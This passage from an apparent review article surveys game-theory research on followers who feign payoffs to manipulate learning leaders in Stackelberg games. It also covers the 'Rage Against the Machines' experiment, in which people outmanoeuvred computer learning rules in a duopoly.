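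*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on target A, 1 from one on target B and nothing from a failed attack. Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three quarters of the time, so attacking either target earns the attacker 0.75 on average. The attacker chooses A because the model assumes that the attacker, who moves second, breaks ties in the defender's favour.

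If the attacker instead behaves as though A were worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time, and the attacker earns 1.5 by attacking A. The defender's expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The attacker loses nothing by pretending at this point, because it would attack A anyway.

The feigned payoffs make the game look zero-sum, as if the attacker gained exactly what the defender lost. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff against any attacker. The defender could have worked out that strategy without learning anything.

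The defender can remove the incentive to pretend by guarding B slightly less often than A. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally then has to attack B to keep up the pretence, and earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have earned honestly.

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the leader applies this idea more generally and commits to a menu with one strategy for each type the follower might appear to be. A leader that ignores deception can lose almost everything it could have earned, but deception can also help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma where the follower moves second, a follower who seems to prefer returning cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, so each loses 1 instead of 2. The borrower who repays loans to get more of them uses the same strategy.

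Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, let the follower imitate any payoffs. One of their examples works like an ultimatum game. The leader keeps a share x of 1 and leaves 1 − x for the follower, who can take an outside payment of 0.1 instead. An honest follower gets 0.1. A follower who acts as though the outside payment were worth 1 gets the whole amount, just as a responder known for rejecting low offers gets better ones.

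If the earlier mover learns only from the later mover's responses, the later mover can bring about any outcome that gives the earlier mover at least its maximin payoff. It responds as desired to the strategy it wants the earlier mover to choose, and responds to every other strategy in the way that hurts the earlier mover most. In the contest, the earlier mover's maximin payoff is 0, so by this standard the later mover can get the 143 that the harshest rule earns. Birmpas and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can find the later mover's best pretence, or one arbitrarily close to it.

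Gan, Guo and colleagues, like Birmpas and colleagues, study what players earn once the leader has finished learning. Neither group counts what the follower gives up while the leader is learning, and that loss determines whether teaching is worthwhile.

### Leaders that learn slowly

A leader can raise that cost by waiting before it acts on what it sees. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a follower who knows the leader's learning rule and discounts later payoffs by γ each round. If a reply can't affect the leader's choices for D rounds, and the follower earns between 0 and 1 a round, the most it can gain later by a misleading reply is

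γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + ... = γᴰ / (1 − γ).

The later mover will never give up more now than the discounted value of the most it could gain later. In the contest, matching an investment of 64 costs the later mover 8, and its earnings in any later round lie between 0 and 144. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, matching is unprofitable if it takes 50 rounds to affect those earnings. With γ = 0.99, the delay has to be 746 rounds.

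The follower can still gain from lies that reduce its immediate payoff only slightly, so the leader also needs a rule that tolerates small errors in the replies. Waiting also keeps the leader using poor strategies for longer. Haghtalab and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the difference between what the leader earns and what it would have earned by using the best fixed strategy against an honest follower from the start. For guarding a given number of targets, they design a rule whose total regret grows roughly with the sum of the logarithm of the number of rounds and 1/(1 − γ). The average regret per round therefore approaches zero in a long game, but total regret is larger when the follower is more patient.

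The method assumes that the follower is less patient than the leader. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, ask what happens if both are equally patient. They start from a known result about a seller who repeatedly offers a good to one buyer without knowing how much the buyer values it. No policy that changes the price in response to the buyer's choices earns more than charging the best single-round price every time. For example, if the buyer values the good at either 10 or 4, the seller would like to charge 10 and drop the price to 4 after a refusal, but then a buyer who values it at 10 would also refuse in order to get the lower price.

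Albert and colleagues find that pricing is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain by learning from a fully strategic follower approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. Pricing probably differs because every buyer wants a lower price, whereas followers in random games want different things and have less reason to imitate one another. The contest looks more like pricing, since every later mover wants the earlier mover to invest less. The result for random games also requires the leader to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns, which earlier movers in the experiments could not do.

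*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits the follower's total manipulation to a budget instead of assuming that the follower is impatient. It establishes the leader's minimum regret for a given budget and shows that a simple learning rule comes within a constant factor of that minimum when the follower is approximately rational. In one example, the manipulation helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in the leader's estimates.

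### People against computer learners

An experimenter can control the learner's rule by having a computer follow it. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people play a duopoly for 40 rounds against a computer. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score table, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. Participants knew that a fixed algorithm chose the other firm's output, but not which algorithm.

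Both firms chose their output at the same time, and each earned 108 minus total output on every unit, as long as the price stayed above zero. In the Cournot equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. A Stackelberg leader would produce 54 and earn 1,458, and its follower would produce 27 and earn 729.

The computer followed one of five rules, with some randomness:

- **Best response:** choose the best response to the person's last output.
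- **Fictitious play:** best respond to everything the person has produced so far.
- **Trial and error:** keep moving output in the same direction while profit rises, and turn back when it falls.
- **Reinforcement:** choose outputs more often if they, or outputs close to them, have earned more.
- **Imitation:** copy whichever firm earned more in the last round.

The table shows average outputs in the main internet sessions. The last two columns give the share of people in all sessions who produced at least 50 in 36 or more of the 40 rounds.

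| Computer's rule | People's output | Computer's output | Led on first attempt | Led on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | 19% | 32% |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | 13% | 11% |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | 14% | 25% |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 | 15% | 14% |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | 15% | 11% |

People earned substantially more than every kind of computer except the imitators. But on their first attempt, people facing computers that used best response, fictitious play or trial and error averaged slightly less than the equilibrium payoff of 1,296. Those who played again did better than that against best response and fictitious play.

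There is some evidence that the gains came from looking ahead. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who always knew the computer's next output and best responded to it, without considering later rounds. People on repeat attempts earned more than this player against computers using best response, reinforcement or trial and error, although they were much worse at predicting the computer's next move. They earned less than this player against fictitious play and much less against imitation.

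An imitator is hard to teach because, whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more also earns more. A person who raises output to make the computer produce less gives it a larger output to copy. Average profits against imitators were less than half of those against the first three rules, and even the best players earned less than the equilibrium profit.

Players scored highest against reinforcement learners, mostly by luck. The top player averaged 2,117 because the computer happened to settle on an output of about 10. Of the 100 best results, 52 came against reinforcement learning, 27 against trial and error and 21 against best response.

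One person facing the best-response computer repeated a cycle of four outputs and earned more than a Stackelberg leader would. The table shows the cycle without the computer's randomness.

| Person produces | Computer produces | Person earns | Computer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |

Producing 108 floods the market and loses money, but the computer's best response in the next round is to produce nothing. The person then gradually gives the computer back its market share before flooding the market again. This cycle earns an average profit of 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle of whole-number quantities.

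A similar trick would work for a later mover in the contest if the earlier mover always best responded to the last investment it saw. After seeing an investment of 144, the earlier mover would stay out, and the later mover could take the whole prize by investing 1. In the next round the earlier mover would invest 11, and the later mover could reply with 144 again. The later mover would earn 143 in one round and lose about 10 in the next, averaging about 66 per round.

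Whether a teacher can keep earning more than the leader's payoff depends on the learner's rule. A rule has no regret if, in the long run, the player does as well as it would have by making the best single choice every time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a leader who repeats its Stackelberg strategy earns the leader's payoff against any such rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a 2019 result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan on how much more the teacher can earn. If the learner favours whatever has done best on average so far, the teacher can sometimes gain a fixed amount more per round. If the learner also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one choice with another, the teacher's extra gain per round shrinks to zero.

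The teacher's extra gain also shrinks in zero-sum games against a common family of no-regret rules. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies for a teacher who knows the learner's rule and tries to extract as much as possible. If the learner's learning speed is well chosen, the total extracted grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies another way learners can be vulnerable. The follower's rule favours options it has seldom tried, and the leader first distorts the follower's record of past rewards, then changes strategy.

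People seem less inclined to teach other people than to teach computers. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with a similar duopoly experiment in which people played both firms. The human pairs produced about 9% less than the Cournot level on average, whereas people facing computers produced 33% more, or 17% more when they played in the laboratory for money. The human pairs played only 25 rounds and faced slightly different prices, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about fairness toward another person, expect retaliation, or think a person is harder to fool than a program.
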